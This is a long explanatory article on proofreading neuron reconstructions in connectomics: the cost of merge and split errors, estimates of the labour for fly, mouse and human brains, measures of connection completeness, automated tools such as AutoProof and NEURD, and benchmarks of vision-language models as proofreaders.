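If merge errors and split errors take equally long to fix, the software should join any two segments that more likely than not belong together. If a merge error takes 43 minutes to fix and a split error takes 2.4, the software should join two segments only when the probability that they belong together is above about 95 percent. If a merge error takes 10 minutes instead, the cutoff falls to about 81 percent.

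Suppose there are 3,000 candidate pairs. 1,000 of them have a 97 percent chance of belonging together, another 1,000 have an 85 percent chance, and the remaining 1,000 have a 60 percent chance. The table shows the expected repair time for four policies.

| Pairs joined automatically | Merge errors | Split errors left | Hours if a merge takes 43 minutes | Hours if a merge takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
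| None | 0 | 2,420 | 97 | 97 |
| 97 percent group | 30 | 1,450 | 80 | 63 |
| 97 and 85 percent groups | 180 | 600 | 153 | 54 |
| All | 580 | 0 | 416 | 97 |

When merge errors are slow to fix, the best policy leaves 1,450 split errors for people to join. Faster cutting tools reduce the repair time needed under a policy that merges more readily. But the calculation assumes that people find every error. An unnoticed merge error can put a false connection into a published finding, which is a reason to merge more cautiously than repair times alone would suggest.

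Software rarely produces a true probability, so teams try many cutoffs and compare the results with ground truth. Sheridan and colleagues chose theirs using 12 hand-traced skeletons. Other teams try to limit merge errors at earlier stages. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a songbird reconstruction that began with deliberately small pieces, almost free of merge errors, and joined them afterwards. *Efficient Connectivity-Preserving Instance Segmentation with Supervoxel-Based Loss Function* (2025) describes a training setting that penalizes merge errors more than split errors.

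As a result, proofreaders deal with many more possible split errors than merge errors. *NeuTu* reports that, for one map of a fly's mushroom body, a brain region involved in memory, proofreaders reviewed 903,309 possible split errors and corrected merge errors in 9,870 objects. In *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert checked 500 randomly chosen neurons of one type and found merge errors in six.

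Some researchers question whether merges still deserve such a heavy penalty. The 2013 paper on automatic reconstruction already weighted splits and merges equally and provided a tool for separating merged cells. Sheridan and colleagues note that newer tools make it much easier to cut merged cells apart. Their score counts the joins and cuts a proofreader would need to make with such a tool. It mostly ranked segmentation methods in the same order as variation of information did.

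### How corrections change the network

An edit history lets researchers rebuild the wiring diagram at earlier stages and see what the corrections changed. Martinez and colleagues did this for a reconstruction of a zebrafish spinal cord that had received about 50,000 edits, most of them joins. At each of 11 points in the edit history, they calculated 15 statistics, such as the number of disconnected parts and how unequally connections are spread among neurons. Merge errors distort these statistics by creating false hubs and shortcuts, while split errors leave isolated fragments.

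Six of the 15 statistics followed curves that leveled off. On average, they reached 50 percent of their projected final values after 18,600 edits, 90 percent after 47,600 and 99 percent after 71,100. They gained 2.7 percentage points per thousand edits up to 50 percent, and about 1.3 between 80 and 90 percent. The much steeper drop in this rate after 90 percent is a forecast, because nobody had made those edits yet. The method also favors finding diminishing returns, because the team fitted only curves that move steadily toward a limit.

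The same analysis of the hemibrain, a map of part of a female fly's brain, covered 1.73 million edits. Twelve statistics leveled off, and together they appeared to be more than 95 percent of the way to their limits. But individual connections can still be wrong when a statistic is stable. The zebrafish statistics were at least 85 percent of the way to their limits when fewer than 20 percent of synapses had a fully proofread neuron on both sides.

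Late edits can add many synapses without changing the overall pattern of connections. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* compared the same neurons before and after intensive proofreading of the ellipsoid body, a region that helps flies navigate. Proofreaders had mainly attached small dendrite fragments. The neurons gained synapses with known partners, but the share from each partner stayed nearly the same, except for some neurons with only minor branches in the region. This suggests that missing twigs have little effect on the pattern when a neuron's main branches are already in place, but a missing axon can remove whole groups of partners at once.

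The neuroscientist Benjamin Pedigo measured changes in individual connections instead of summary statistics. In Pedigo's *Network-wise statistics*, the data are 163 inhibitory neurons from mouse visual cortex over the first 15 months of proofreading. If A(t) is the table of connection strengths at time t, the change between two dates is

‖A(t₁) − A(t₂)‖ = √Σ (aᵢⱼ(t₁) − aᵢⱼ(t₂))²

One connection that gains ten synapses counts as much as 100 connections that gain one each. Pedigo plots the monthly change beside the monthly number of edits, but draws no conclusion about whether early edits matter more. The measure also shows only how much the network changed, not whether it became more accurate.

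The zebrafish results suggest that early edits improve network-wide statistics more than later ones, but this may be because teams often correct the largest objects first. Separating the effect of size from that of timing would require replaying the same edits in a different order. For a scientist who wants to know whether one particular neuron connects to another, the edit that matters could come at any point, and the Allen Institute warns in its guide that such questions may need extra checks even on proofread neurons.

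## What proofreading costs and how complete a map it buys

Huang and colleagues call it intractable to correct an entire segmentation, so teams that map a whole brain proofread to a chosen level of completeness and leave some errors in place. Three fly projects have published how much proofreading this took. The table converts their totals at 1,800 hours per person-year.

| Map | Neurons | Proofreading effort | Average per neuron |
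|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire (female brain) | 139,255 | about 33 person-years | 26 minutes |
| BANC (female brain and nerve cord) | 155,916 | about 38.6 person-years | 27 minutes |
| Male fly (brain and nerve cord) | 166,691 | about 44 person-years | 29 minutes |

BANC, short for Brain And Nerve Cord, appeared in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (*Nature*, 2026). Over about three and a half years, 155 proofreaders spent an average of about 450 hours each on it. Its neuron count includes some cells that they proofread only roughly. The older hemibrain covers only part of one brain, but it is commonly said to have taken about 50 person-years, more than any of these three maps.

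Half an hour per neuron is far less than experts once expected. Before anyone had mapped a whole adult fly brain, Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis estimated that it would take 500 to 5,000 person-years of manual labor. FlyWire took about 33. Their estimate assumed the methods of the time, and they also predicted that better segmentation would probably produce a complete map within five years. Estimates for larger brains should likewise be read as the labor required if methods don't improve.

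### What a mouse would cost

The best-known estimate for a mouse comes from the summary of *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British health research charity Wellcome. The estimate is that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is about 2.6 hours for each of 70 million neurons, more than five times as long as a fly neuron takes.

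*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) gives a cost breakdown adapted from the same report. Imaging would cost $300 million, aligning and segmenting the images $800 million, and proofreading between $7 billion and $21 billion. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a nonprofit developing a method meant to remove most of the proofreading, puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but the listed figures give 86 to 95 percent. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* adds that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and that the whole project could take up to 17 years.

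Mouse neurons cost more to proofread mainly because they are bigger. The synapse-rich part of a fly's brain fills 0.0175 cubic millimeters. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) gives the volume of a mouse brain as about 500 cubic millimeters. The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as FlyWire's fly but more than 28,000 times the volume, so it has over 50 times as much tissue per neuron.

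Wiring length is a better guide to the work, because a proofreader has to follow the wire. Dorkenwald and colleagues measured about 149 meters of wiring in the FlyWire brain, or 1.1 millimeters per neuron. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of several kilometers per cubic millimeter for mouse cortex. If "several" means three, and the rest of the brain is as densely wired as the cortex, a mouse brain has 1,500 kilometers of wiring, or about 21 millimeters per neuron. If errors occur at a constant rate along the wire, the average mouse neuron has about 20 times as many as the average fly neuron.

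Mouse neurons also needed far more corrections than fly neurons. FlyWire's 3 million edits come to about 22 per fly neuron. E11 Bio (2025) reports that some 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million manual fixes, or roughly 700 each. The two projects used different images and software and may count edits differently, but counting differences are unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap.

At FlyWire's pace of about 24 minutes per millimeter of wire, proofreading a mouse brain would take around 330,000 person-years. On these rough numbers, Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years already assumes a faster pace than the fly teams achieved.

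Even so, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. Proofreading a mouse brain would cost $100 to $300 per neuron, close to the zebrafish figure. Better software has so far offset the growth in neuron size, but the number of neurons has grown much faster than the cost per neuron has fallen. The problem is worse for human brains. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting H01, a cubic-millimeter sample of human cortex. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take some 300 billion hours, or 167 million person-years.

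### PATHFINDER scores shapes

Mapping a whole mouse brain is affordable only if software makes far fewer errors. PATHFINDER, a reconstruction system from Google and its partners, is the largest reported step toward that. It starts with an over-segmented volume, in which flood-filling networks have broken each neuron into several pieces. It then proposes ways to assemble the pieces into neurons, scores how plausible the resulting shapes are, and searches for the best combination.

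Unlike ordinary agglomeration, PATHFINDER also checks the shape that a join would produce, much as a proofreader does in a 3D view. Its shape classifier takes 8,192 points from the surface of a wire, all within 10 micrometers of a central point, and scores how plausible that shape is for a real neuron. Changing the threshold for rejecting a shape trades split errors against merge errors.

The classifier learns from plausible and implausible examples. The plausible ones are fragments of axons that people have proofread, and the developers make the implausible ones by joining fragments of two different neurons. Proofread axons are scarce, and the team had only 1,795 for training, so earlier human proofreading limits how good the classifier can become.

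PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods when tested on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. Its developers report that this raises proofreading throughput by "up to 84×" relative to prior estimates for a whole mouse brain. A tenfold drop in errors would not by itself make the work 84 times faster, so some of the gain must have another source, possibly the older estimates used as the baseline. The developers did not compare the same proofreaders doing the same job with and without the system.

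### Synthetic neurons for training

MoGen, short for Neuronal Morphology Generation, addresses the shortage of training examples by generating artificial ones. It uses a technique called flow matching. Take a random cloud of points, **x**₀, and the point cloud of a real fragment, **x**₁. A cloud partway between them is

**x**ₜ = (1 − t)·**x**₀ + t·**x**₁, for t between 0 and 1.

The straight path from the first cloud to the second has the constant velocity **x**₁ − **x**₀. During training, a neural network learns to predict that velocity from **x**ₜ and t. To produce a new shape, the program starts with fresh random points and moves them step by step along the predicted velocities until t reaches 1.

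Rieger and colleagues used MoGen only for implausible examples. If a synthetic axon meant to look real contained a flaw, such as a detached scrap, the classifier would learn to accept that flaw, but a slightly flawed bad merge is still a valid example of a bad merge. When they replaced 10 percent of the real implausible examples with synthetic ones, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 93.9 to 94.6 percent. Replacing half of them made the score slightly worse than using no synthetic examples, and with synthetic examples alone it fell to 66.7 percent.

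In the full reconstruction, the number of split and merge errors per millimeter of axon fell 4.4 percent, from 0.7947 to 0.7595. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, attribute most of this drop to fewer merge errors, which take longest to repair. The team trained three copies of each classifier but used only the median one for the full reconstruction, so it is hard to tell how much of such a small gain is due to chance.

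### Where the 157 person-years come from

Google's researchers estimate that this 4.4 percent reduction in errors would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If effort falls in proportion to errors, proofreading without MoGen would take 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. But dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by PATHFINDER's factor of 84 gives only about 1,200.

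The two results differ only because the calculations start from different workloads. Rieger and colleagues start from 300,000 person-years, which they describe as the lower estimate in the Wellcome report, whereas Wellcome's summary gives about 100,000.

| Starting workload | After dividing by 84 | Saved by 4.4 percent fewer errors | Time per mouse neuron before MoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 person-years | about 3,570 | 157 | 5.5 minutes |
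| 100,000 person-years | about 1,190 | 52 | 1.8 minutes |

Neither page explains why the report's workload appears as both 100,000 and 300,000 person-years. The cost range may help explain the difference, since $7 billion for 100,000 person-years and $21 billion for 300,000 both come to $70,000 per person-year, but the match could be a coincidence.

The factor of 84 affects the result far more than the choice of starting point does, and there are reasons to doubt it would hold for a whole brain. It is the top of a range and comes from axons in one piece of cortex, but the calculation applies it to every kind of wire in every region.

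Proofreaders would also have very little time for each correction. With three kilometers of wire per cubic millimeter and 0.79 errors per millimeter, a mouse brain reconstruction would still contain about 1.2 billion errors. Dividing 3,570 person-years among them gives 19 seconds per error. Proofreaders on the male fly took around 2.4 minutes per orphan fragment, and a merge error can take ten minutes or more. A mouse project would need much faster tools to stay within the projected 3,570 person-years, or would have to leave most of the errors uncorrected.

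Leaving most of them alone may be acceptable, since the fly teams did roughly the same with small twigs. If the full gain held, proofreading would cost $83 million to $250 million, less than the imaging. But *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still calls proofreading the rate-limiting step in connectomics.

### Connection completeness

Researchers usually measure a connectome's completeness separately for each side of its synapses. Presynaptic completeness is the share of detected sending sides that belong to an identified neuron, and postsynaptic completeness is the same share for receiving sides. Scientists can determine which neurons a synapse connects only if they have identified the neurons on both sides. Berg and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter measure, connection completeness, the share of detected synaptic connections with identified neurons on both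 sides.

If a is the presynaptic share and b the postsynaptic share, and identifying one side makes the other neither more nor less likely to be identified, then

connection completeness ≈ a × b

| Map | Sending side identified | Receiving side identified | Product | Both sides identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | 93.7% | 44.7% | 41.9% | about 42% |
| Male fly (2025 preprint) | 94% | 42% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
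| BANC | 74% | 23% | 17.0% | 18% |

FlyWire's last figure follows from its 54.5 million synapses between identified neurons, out of about 130 million detected.

BANC is the only real test of the formula here. When 94 percent of sending sides and 42 percent of receiving sides have a name, the share of synapses with both must lie between 36 and 42 percent however the two are related, so the product, 39.5 percent, is necessarily close. In BANC the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 23 percent, and it was 18, one point above the product. Differences between regions in image quality or proofreading could explain the small excess, because the two sides of a synapse would then tend to be identified together.

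In all three maps, the receiving side of connections is less complete than the sending side. Most receiving sites in a fly are on twigs, which FlyWire's teams mostly skipped. Each sending site also connects to several receiving sites, so attaching one piece of axon can identify the sending neuron for many connections at once. The receiving sites of those connections may be on several twigs from different neurons, and each twig needs its own correction.

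Work on twigs therefore raises connection completeness most. In BANC, identifying another 20 percent of the receiving sides would add about 15 points to the product, compared with about 5 for another 20 percent of the sending sides. But attaching twigs is slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that people would need four person-years to attach the 200,000 small fragments that AutoProof joined automatically in the male fly, and these raised completeness by only 1.3 points. That is about 3 person-years per point, while the map as a whole averaged 1.1. At that rate, going from 40 to 60 percent would take about 60 more person-years, and probably longer, since the fragments keep getting smaller.

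More hours of proofreading don't always produce a more complete map. BANC's proofreaders put in more work than FlyWire's, but the share of connections with both sides identified was less than half of FlyWire's. BANC covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, and its images and automatic segmentation differ from FlyWire's. The published totals don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. BANC's figure also counts cells that have a type label even if nobody fully proofread them, so it would probably be somewhat lower by the standard used for the male fly.

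A map can be nearly complete by one measure and less than half complete by another. In the male fly, 98.9 percent of the nuclei that software assigned to neurons lie in a proofread cell, so the list of neurons is almost complete. FlyWire's team had 826 neurons proofread a second time, and the published versions matched the corrected ones with an F1 score of 99.2 percent by volume. But twigs take up so little volume that a neuron can be missing most of its inputs without lowering that score much.

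The completeness figure also excludes synapses that the software never detected. The detectors used on the male fly had an average recall of 81 percent. If people identified both partners equally often for true and false detections, the map includes both partners for about 0.401 × 0.81, or roughly a third, of the actual synapses.

### What an incomplete map can still show

A connection between two neurons usually consists of several synapses, so the map can be missing most of them and still show the connection. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected when the map contains at least five synapses from one to the other, which filters out most false detections. According to a companion study, a threshold of two is more suitable in the optic lobes, where neurons are smaller.

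Suppose a connection has n detected synapses, and each has an independent chance q of having both sides identified. The chance that at least five remain in the map is then

P = Σ (n choose k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to n.

| Synapses in the connection | Chance of passing the threshold at 40 percent completeness | At 18 percent completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 37% | 2% |
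| 30 | over 99% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Strong connections are therefore unlikely to be missed, even in BANC. FlyWire contains nearly 16,000 connections with more than 100 synapses each. Other things being equal, a strong connection is also more likely to matter to the receiving cell. The table is somewhat optimistic, because synapses on the same twig go missing together. If all 30 synapses from one neuron to another are on a single branch of the receiving cell, one split error can remove them all from the map.

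Agreement between animals provides a separate check. A random gap in one map is unlikely to recur at the same place in another, so a connection that appears in several flies is probably real. FlyWire and the hemibrain largely agree on strong connections where they overlap. Despite its 18 percent, BANC also agrees closely with other maps in comparisons between cell types that use normalized synapse counts. Normalizing makes up for evenly spread gaps. However, a little of this agreement is built in, because the BANC team took most of its type labels from earlier maps and matched some neurons partly by their connections.

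Conclusions about connections that seem to be absent are the most at risk. At 40 percent completeness, a ten-synapse connection will more often than not fall below the five-synapse threshold, so an empty entry in the wiring table does little to rule out a weak connection between two neurons. Counts of a neuron's partners are likely to be too low for the same reason. FlyWire's median neuron has 11 input and 13 output partners at that threshold, and a more complete map would probably raise both numbers.

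An incomplete map is more likely to miss part of a long route through the network than to miss a single connection. If a signal has to pass through three moderately strong connections of 30 synapses each, a map as complete as BANC has about a 27 percent chance of showing the whole route.

Uneven gaps in a map distort the relative strengths of a neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 100 synapses from A in a region where the map is 60 percent complete, and 100 from B in a region where it is 20 percent complete. The map shows 60 and 20, so A looks three times as important. FlyWire's completeness varies between brain regions. Differences in completeness can also distort comparisons between animals. If one fly were mapped as completely as the male fly and another only as completely as BANC, their raw synapse counts would differ more than twofold even if their wiring were identical, and a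 reader could mistake the gap for a sex difference.

FlyWire includes only chemical synapses. Proofreading can't add electrical ones, where current passes directly from cell to cell, because the images are too coarse to identify them. A scientist who needs to know whether one particular neuron has a chemical synapse onto another doesn't have to wait for the whole map, because finishing the twigs of two neurons is a small job compared with finishing those of all 139,255 in FlyWire.

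## Machines that proofread

Every decision a proofreader makes can also be used to train software. The male fly project's database kept the segmentation from before and after each edit, so it accumulated tens of thousands of human decisions about whether two pieces belong to the same neuron. Huang and colleagues, who built AutoProof to learn from these decisions, report that labs don't usually use such data to train their segmentation software.

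AutoProof started with focused merging, in which a proofreader accepts or rejects a join that software has suggested. The team trained AutoProof on 40,000 of these decisions, half acceptances and half rejections. They tested it on another 20,000, of which proofreaders had accepted 20 percent, the same share as in the whole project.

### How AutoProof judges a join

The main part of AutoProof is a convolutional neural network, a type of network that detects local patterns in images. For each suggested join, the network receives a cube of the image about one micrometer wide, centered on the place where the two pieces might connect. Two masks mark which voxels belong to each piece, because the image alone doesn't show which pieces might be joined. A third mask marks the voxels near synapses. Annotators had noticed that a neuron's true endings are often at synapses, so a piece that stops where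 there is no synapse probably continues in another piece.

Two other programs use information from outside the cube. One samples 2,048 points from the two pieces, across a region almost ten micrometers wide, and scores the shape they would form together. The other compares the pieces' synaptic partners, since two parts of the same neuron should tend to share inputs and outputs. A final classifier combines these two scores with the image network's. The image network alone did much better than the agglomeration scores that had selected the candidates, and adding the other two programs improved the results only slightly.

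At one setting, AutoProof reached 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall. The 20,000 test candidates include 4,000 true joins, so at this setting AutoProof finds 3,600 of them. These are 90 percent of its proposals, so it makes 4,000 proposals in total. Reviewers who check only these proposals make 4,000 decisions instead of 20,000, which saves 80 percent of the work. They reject the 400 wrong proposals, so the map gains no merge errors, but the 400 true joins that AutoProof missed remain as split errors. The paper's abstract is correct about the 80 percent saving, but its conclusion mistakenly gives a 20 percent reduction in time.

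A lab could also accept all 4,000 proposals without review, which would create 400 merge errors. At ten minutes each, repairing them would take 67 hours, or an average of one minute per proposal. Reviewing the proposals is therefore faster if each decision takes less than a minute. If each repair takes 43 minutes, review is faster as long as a decision takes less than 4.3 minutes. These figures again assume that people would find every error.

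Huang and colleagues calculated the 80 percent saving from the test set and did not time any proofreaders. Their calculation counts every decision as taking the same time, but many of the 16,000 candidates that AutoProof filters out may be obvious ones that a proofreader would reject very quickly.

*Probe-EM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did time people, though with a different tool. The program starts from a piece the user has chosen, searches within 500 nanometers of its loose ends, and suggests how to extend it. Three experienced annotators, each assigned five neurons from a mouse brain, worked 33.4 percent faster on average with its suggestions. Their F1 score rose from 0.865 to 0.922, mostly because of one annotator. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that filtering out most of the decisions may not save the same share of a person's time.

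### 200,000 joins without individual review

Huang and colleagues then applied AutoProof to about a million orphan fragments that the male fly's proofreaders had not examined, each with between 10 and 100 synaptic connections. Attaching them would normally require orphan linking, but the team turned the task into yes-or-no questions. Software listed every proofread neuron that touched a fragment, and the image network scored each pair. In a pilot test on fragments that people had already linked, AutoProof had high precision at some settings, but its recall was lower than in focused merging.

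To decide which joins to accept, the team audited a sample of 2,000 proposals. One proofreader first marked the joins that were unambiguously correct. That proofreader and a second one then both labeled the rest as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the images. They sometimes disagreed, so the measured precision depended on whose labels the team used and how it counted the undetermined cases. The team chose a conservative cutoff with an expected error rate below 3 percent, based on one proofreader's judgments. The second proofreader didn't check the joins that the first had marked as unambiguously correct, so any mistakes among them would have counted as correct joins.

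AutoProof accepted 200,000 joins above the cutoff. These added 309,000 sending sites and 2.4 million receiving sites to identified neurons, which produced the 1.3-point gain in connection completeness. Nobody had planned to do this work by hand, so the joins made the map more complete but didn't reduce the project's labor costs. The estimate that they were equivalent to four person-years of manual work, at 200 fragments a day, covers only the fragments AutoProof attached. Examining all one million fragments at the same pace would have taken about 20 person-years, at 250 working days a year, although people would probably have attached more of them than AutoProof did.

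At an error rate just under 3 percent, up to 6,000 of the accepted joins could be wrong. The team could accept this because each fragment was small. The average fragment had about 12 receiving sites and 1.5 sending sites, so a typical wrong join gives a neuron a dozen false inputs and one or two false outputs. The neuron that the fragment belongs to keeps everything the map had already assigned to it. If the dozen false inputs come from several cells, many of the false connections will also fall below the five-synapse threshold that researchers often use.

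The same error rate would be far more harmful for larger pieces. If software joined 10,000 pairs of neuron backbones and 3 percent of the joins were wrong, each of the 300 false joins could add hundreds of false connections to the wiring diagram. People had already dealt with the large pieces in the male fly, so AutoProof worked only where a single mistake could do little damage.

A low average error rate doesn't rule out some poor decisions. Based on the repair effort discussed earlier, the cutoff for an automatic join is 81 or 95 percent. AutoProof's accepted joins were at least 97 percent correct on average, but those just above the cutoff are probably less reliable. A team can check whether its cutoff is too low by auditing those joins separately.

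### Hand-written rules for merge errors

AutoProof joins pieces but doesn't check for wrong joins, called merge errors. Huang and colleagues tried to find them using predictions of which chemical each synapse releases. A neuron should release only one such chemical, so an object that seems to release two may contain two neurons. The predictions weren't accurate enough, and a simple search produced too many false leads.

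In *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) instead wrote rules for what a merge error looks like. NEURD first converts a neuron's 3D shape into a tree rooted at the cell body. Each unbranched stretch of the neuron becomes one node, and NEURD records its width, synapses and branching angle. It then uses the rules to search the tree for patterns that are unlikely in a real neuron, such as a sudden change in width along a dendrite or an axon branch that doubles back sharply toward the cell body.

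When a rule finds an error, NEURD removes everything beyond the error and returns it to the pool of unattached fragments. It also records which rule triggered each edit, so researchers can review all the edits from a bad rule.

Experienced proofreaders at Johns Hopkins checked the suggestions on the MICrONS mouse dataset. The team used their feedback to adjust the rules and identify a subset that seemed safe to run without review. Proofreaders agreed with 99 percent of this subset's edits where one axon had merged with another, and 95 percent where an axon had merged with a dendrite. The team then applied nearly 150,000 of these high-confidence edits to the public dataset.

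Celii and colleagues also report that annotators separated objects with several cell bodies more than three times as fast with NEURD's suggestions as with manual methods. The NeuVue timings described earlier point the other way, but they included repeated votes by novices and came from an earlier stage of the work, so the two comparisons probably measure different processes.

The complete set of rules makes larger changes than the high-confidence subset. Celii and colleagues tested the complete set on the axons of 122 excitatory neurons, which stimulate the cells they connect to. Before NEURD ran, the segmentation assigned these axons 28,390 output synapses, of which 3,636 were correct.

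| | True synapses | False synapses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before NEURD | 3,636 | 24,754 | 13% |
| Removed by NEURD | 1,420 | 24,430 | |
| After NEURD | 2,216 | 324 | 87% |

Precision rose from 13 to 87 percent, but NEURD removed 39 percent of the true synapses. Celii and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because false connections can ruin an analysis, whereas many analyses still work with a representative sample of the true ones. But the remaining synapses may not be representative, because NEURD removes everything beyond a suspected error and so is more likely to discard synapses far from the cell body. An analysis of where an axon's connections go could therefore be biased even if nearly all the remaining connections are real.

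For some questions, such as those about strong connections, removing false connections matters more than keeping every true one. In the uncorrected mouse data, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons appeared to share four or more synapses, but NEURD attributed about 97 percent of these cases to merge errors in the segmentation.

Rules like NEURD's don't need thousands of training examples, and people can read them to see why the software made a cut. But the rules can find only errors that somebody has thought to describe. NEURD can't detect a merge in which two fibers meet end to end in a straight line, because the result looks like a single unbranched fiber. Since it only removes pieces, it can't repair split errors either. A learned model like AutoProof can pick up patterns that nobody has written down, but training it takes many human decisions, and its score doesn't come with an explanation.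 Huang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) found that NEURD's rules can also be difficult to apply outside their usual workflow. NEURD requires a cell body, so the team could run it on only 14 examples from their benchmark, and it identified none of the errors correctly. That sample is too small to establish NEURD's accuracy, but it shows how much the rules depend on having most of a neuron available.

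### Vision-language models as proofreaders

ConnectomeBench tests whether general-purpose AI models can proofread without special training. The models receive pictures of 3D shapes from the top, side and front. They have to identify what kind of object they see, decide whether two pieces belong together, and detect merge errors.

OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model at judging joins, answering 75 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly for flies and 79 percent for mice. Trained students scored 84 and 90 percent. The models and the students both did worse on merge errors, where o4-mini scored 63 and 62 percent and the students scored 74 and 80. A small image network that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own examples did about as well as the students there, scoring 77 and 80 percent.

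Some of o4-mini's mistakes came from wrong assumptions visible in its written explanations. It rejected joins across wide gaps, although missing slices often cause such gaps. It also assumed that a missing piece would be a thin extension, although the two pieces are often the same size. Brown and colleagues wrote seven hints to correct these and similar assumptions. With the hints, o4-mini's accuracy on joins rose from 63 to 75 percent for flies and from 68 to 79 percent for mice.

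The successor, ConnectomeBench2, provides far more training data, with 716,485 expert decisions from maps of mouse, fly, human and zebrafish brains. Brown and colleagues trained a single image model on both the 3D shapes and the microscope images, and they report human-level accuracy across species at judging split errors and identifying merge errors.

Human-level accuracy on a benchmark may be lower than a professional's accuracy at work. The students in the first ConnectomeBench saw only still pictures and got 10 to 26 percent of the yes-or-no questions about joins and merge errors wrong. The optic lobe proofreaders, who could inspect each contact with their usual tools, typically disagreed with the majority in less than 1 percent of cases. That figure measures agreement, not accuracy, but it suggests that people do much better when they can examine more than still pictures.

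Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested newer models on ConnectomeBench2. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. The researchers showed each model several microscope images of the same place, with the relevant pieces tinted, and asked for a one-word answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on sites where the right answer is yes and its accuracy on sites where the right answer is no. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure, however common each answer is.

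Without training, the three open models mostly scored close to 50 percent. The two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did somewhat better. Claude Opus 5 reached 73 percent on split errors in mice and 65 percent in flies, but both commercial models scored only 57 percent on merge errors in flies. Four worked examples raised scores in most cases, though no model exceeded 77 percent.

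Fine-tuning changed this. The researchers kept each open model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights on the full dataset's 531,734 training examples. The best model, Gemma 4 12B, then scored 95.0 percent on split errors and 90.9 percent on merge errors. ConnectomeBench2's own image model scored 94.2 and 91.1 percent using microscope images alone, so a general-purpose model offered little advantage on familiar data.

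Li and colleagues also tested the models on synapse detection. After fine-tuning, the best open models judged whether a marked spot was a synapse with 86 percent accuracy in flies and 94 percent in mice. They identified the sending side correctly 91 percent of the time in flies and 95 percent in mice.

### Calibration and unfamiliar tissue

A lab needs a model's scores to be calibrated before using them to make joins automatically. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 joins a 90 percent chance of being right, about 900 of them are right. The lab can then set a cutoff based directly on how much work repairs take.

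Brown and colleagues found that their ConnectomeBench2 model was well calibrated on data similar to its training data, but that both calibration and accuracy can degrade on unfamiliar data. They could predict where this would happen by measuring the new data's distance from the training data. A lab starting on a new brain region could use this distance to decide where people should review decisions first. They also found that letting the model select which new examples people label could substantially reduce the labeling needed for a new species.

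To test transfer across species, Li and colleagues trained models on only mouse and fly data, with 3,000 sites per species for each type of error, then tested them on human and zebrafish data. The table compares the best fine-tuned vision-language model with the best specialist, a smaller image network trained for just one of the two tasks.

| Data | Error type | Best vision-language model | Best specialist |
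|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse (in training) | Split | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Mouse (in training) | Merge | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Fly (in training) | Split | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Fly (in training) | Merge | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| Human (new) | Split | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| Human (new) | Merge | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| Zebrafish (new) | Split | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Zebrafish (new) | Merge | 82.7% | 74.7% |

The specialists were slightly better at split errors throughout, but the vision-language models led by 8 to 10 points on merge errors in the new species. Li and colleagues suggest that broad training on images and text gives the larger models context that the specialists lack. The lead may be less certain than it looks, because the benchmark's full test set has only 60 human and 54 zebrafish sites for the merge task. Even if the lead is real, 77 percent is too low for a lab to apply the models' decisions without review.

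### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with 91 percent accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when the errors it looks for are rare. Suppose a detector flags 91 percent of the sites that have a merge error (its sensitivity) and passes 91 percent of the sites that don't (its specificity). If 1 percent of 100,000 sites have a merge error, the detector finds 910 of the 1,000 errors. It also flags 9 percent of the other 99,000 sites, which adds 8,910 false alarms. Only about 9 percent of its 9,820 alarms are real.

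In general, if r is the share of sites with an error,

share of alarms that are real = sensitivity × r / [sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)]

The same detector gives very different results as r changes.

| Sites with a merge error | Errors found per 100,000 sites | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,500 | 4,500 | 91% |
| 20% | 18,200 | 7,200 | 72% |
| 1% | 910 | 8,910 | 9% |
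| 0.1% | 91 | 8,991 | 1% |

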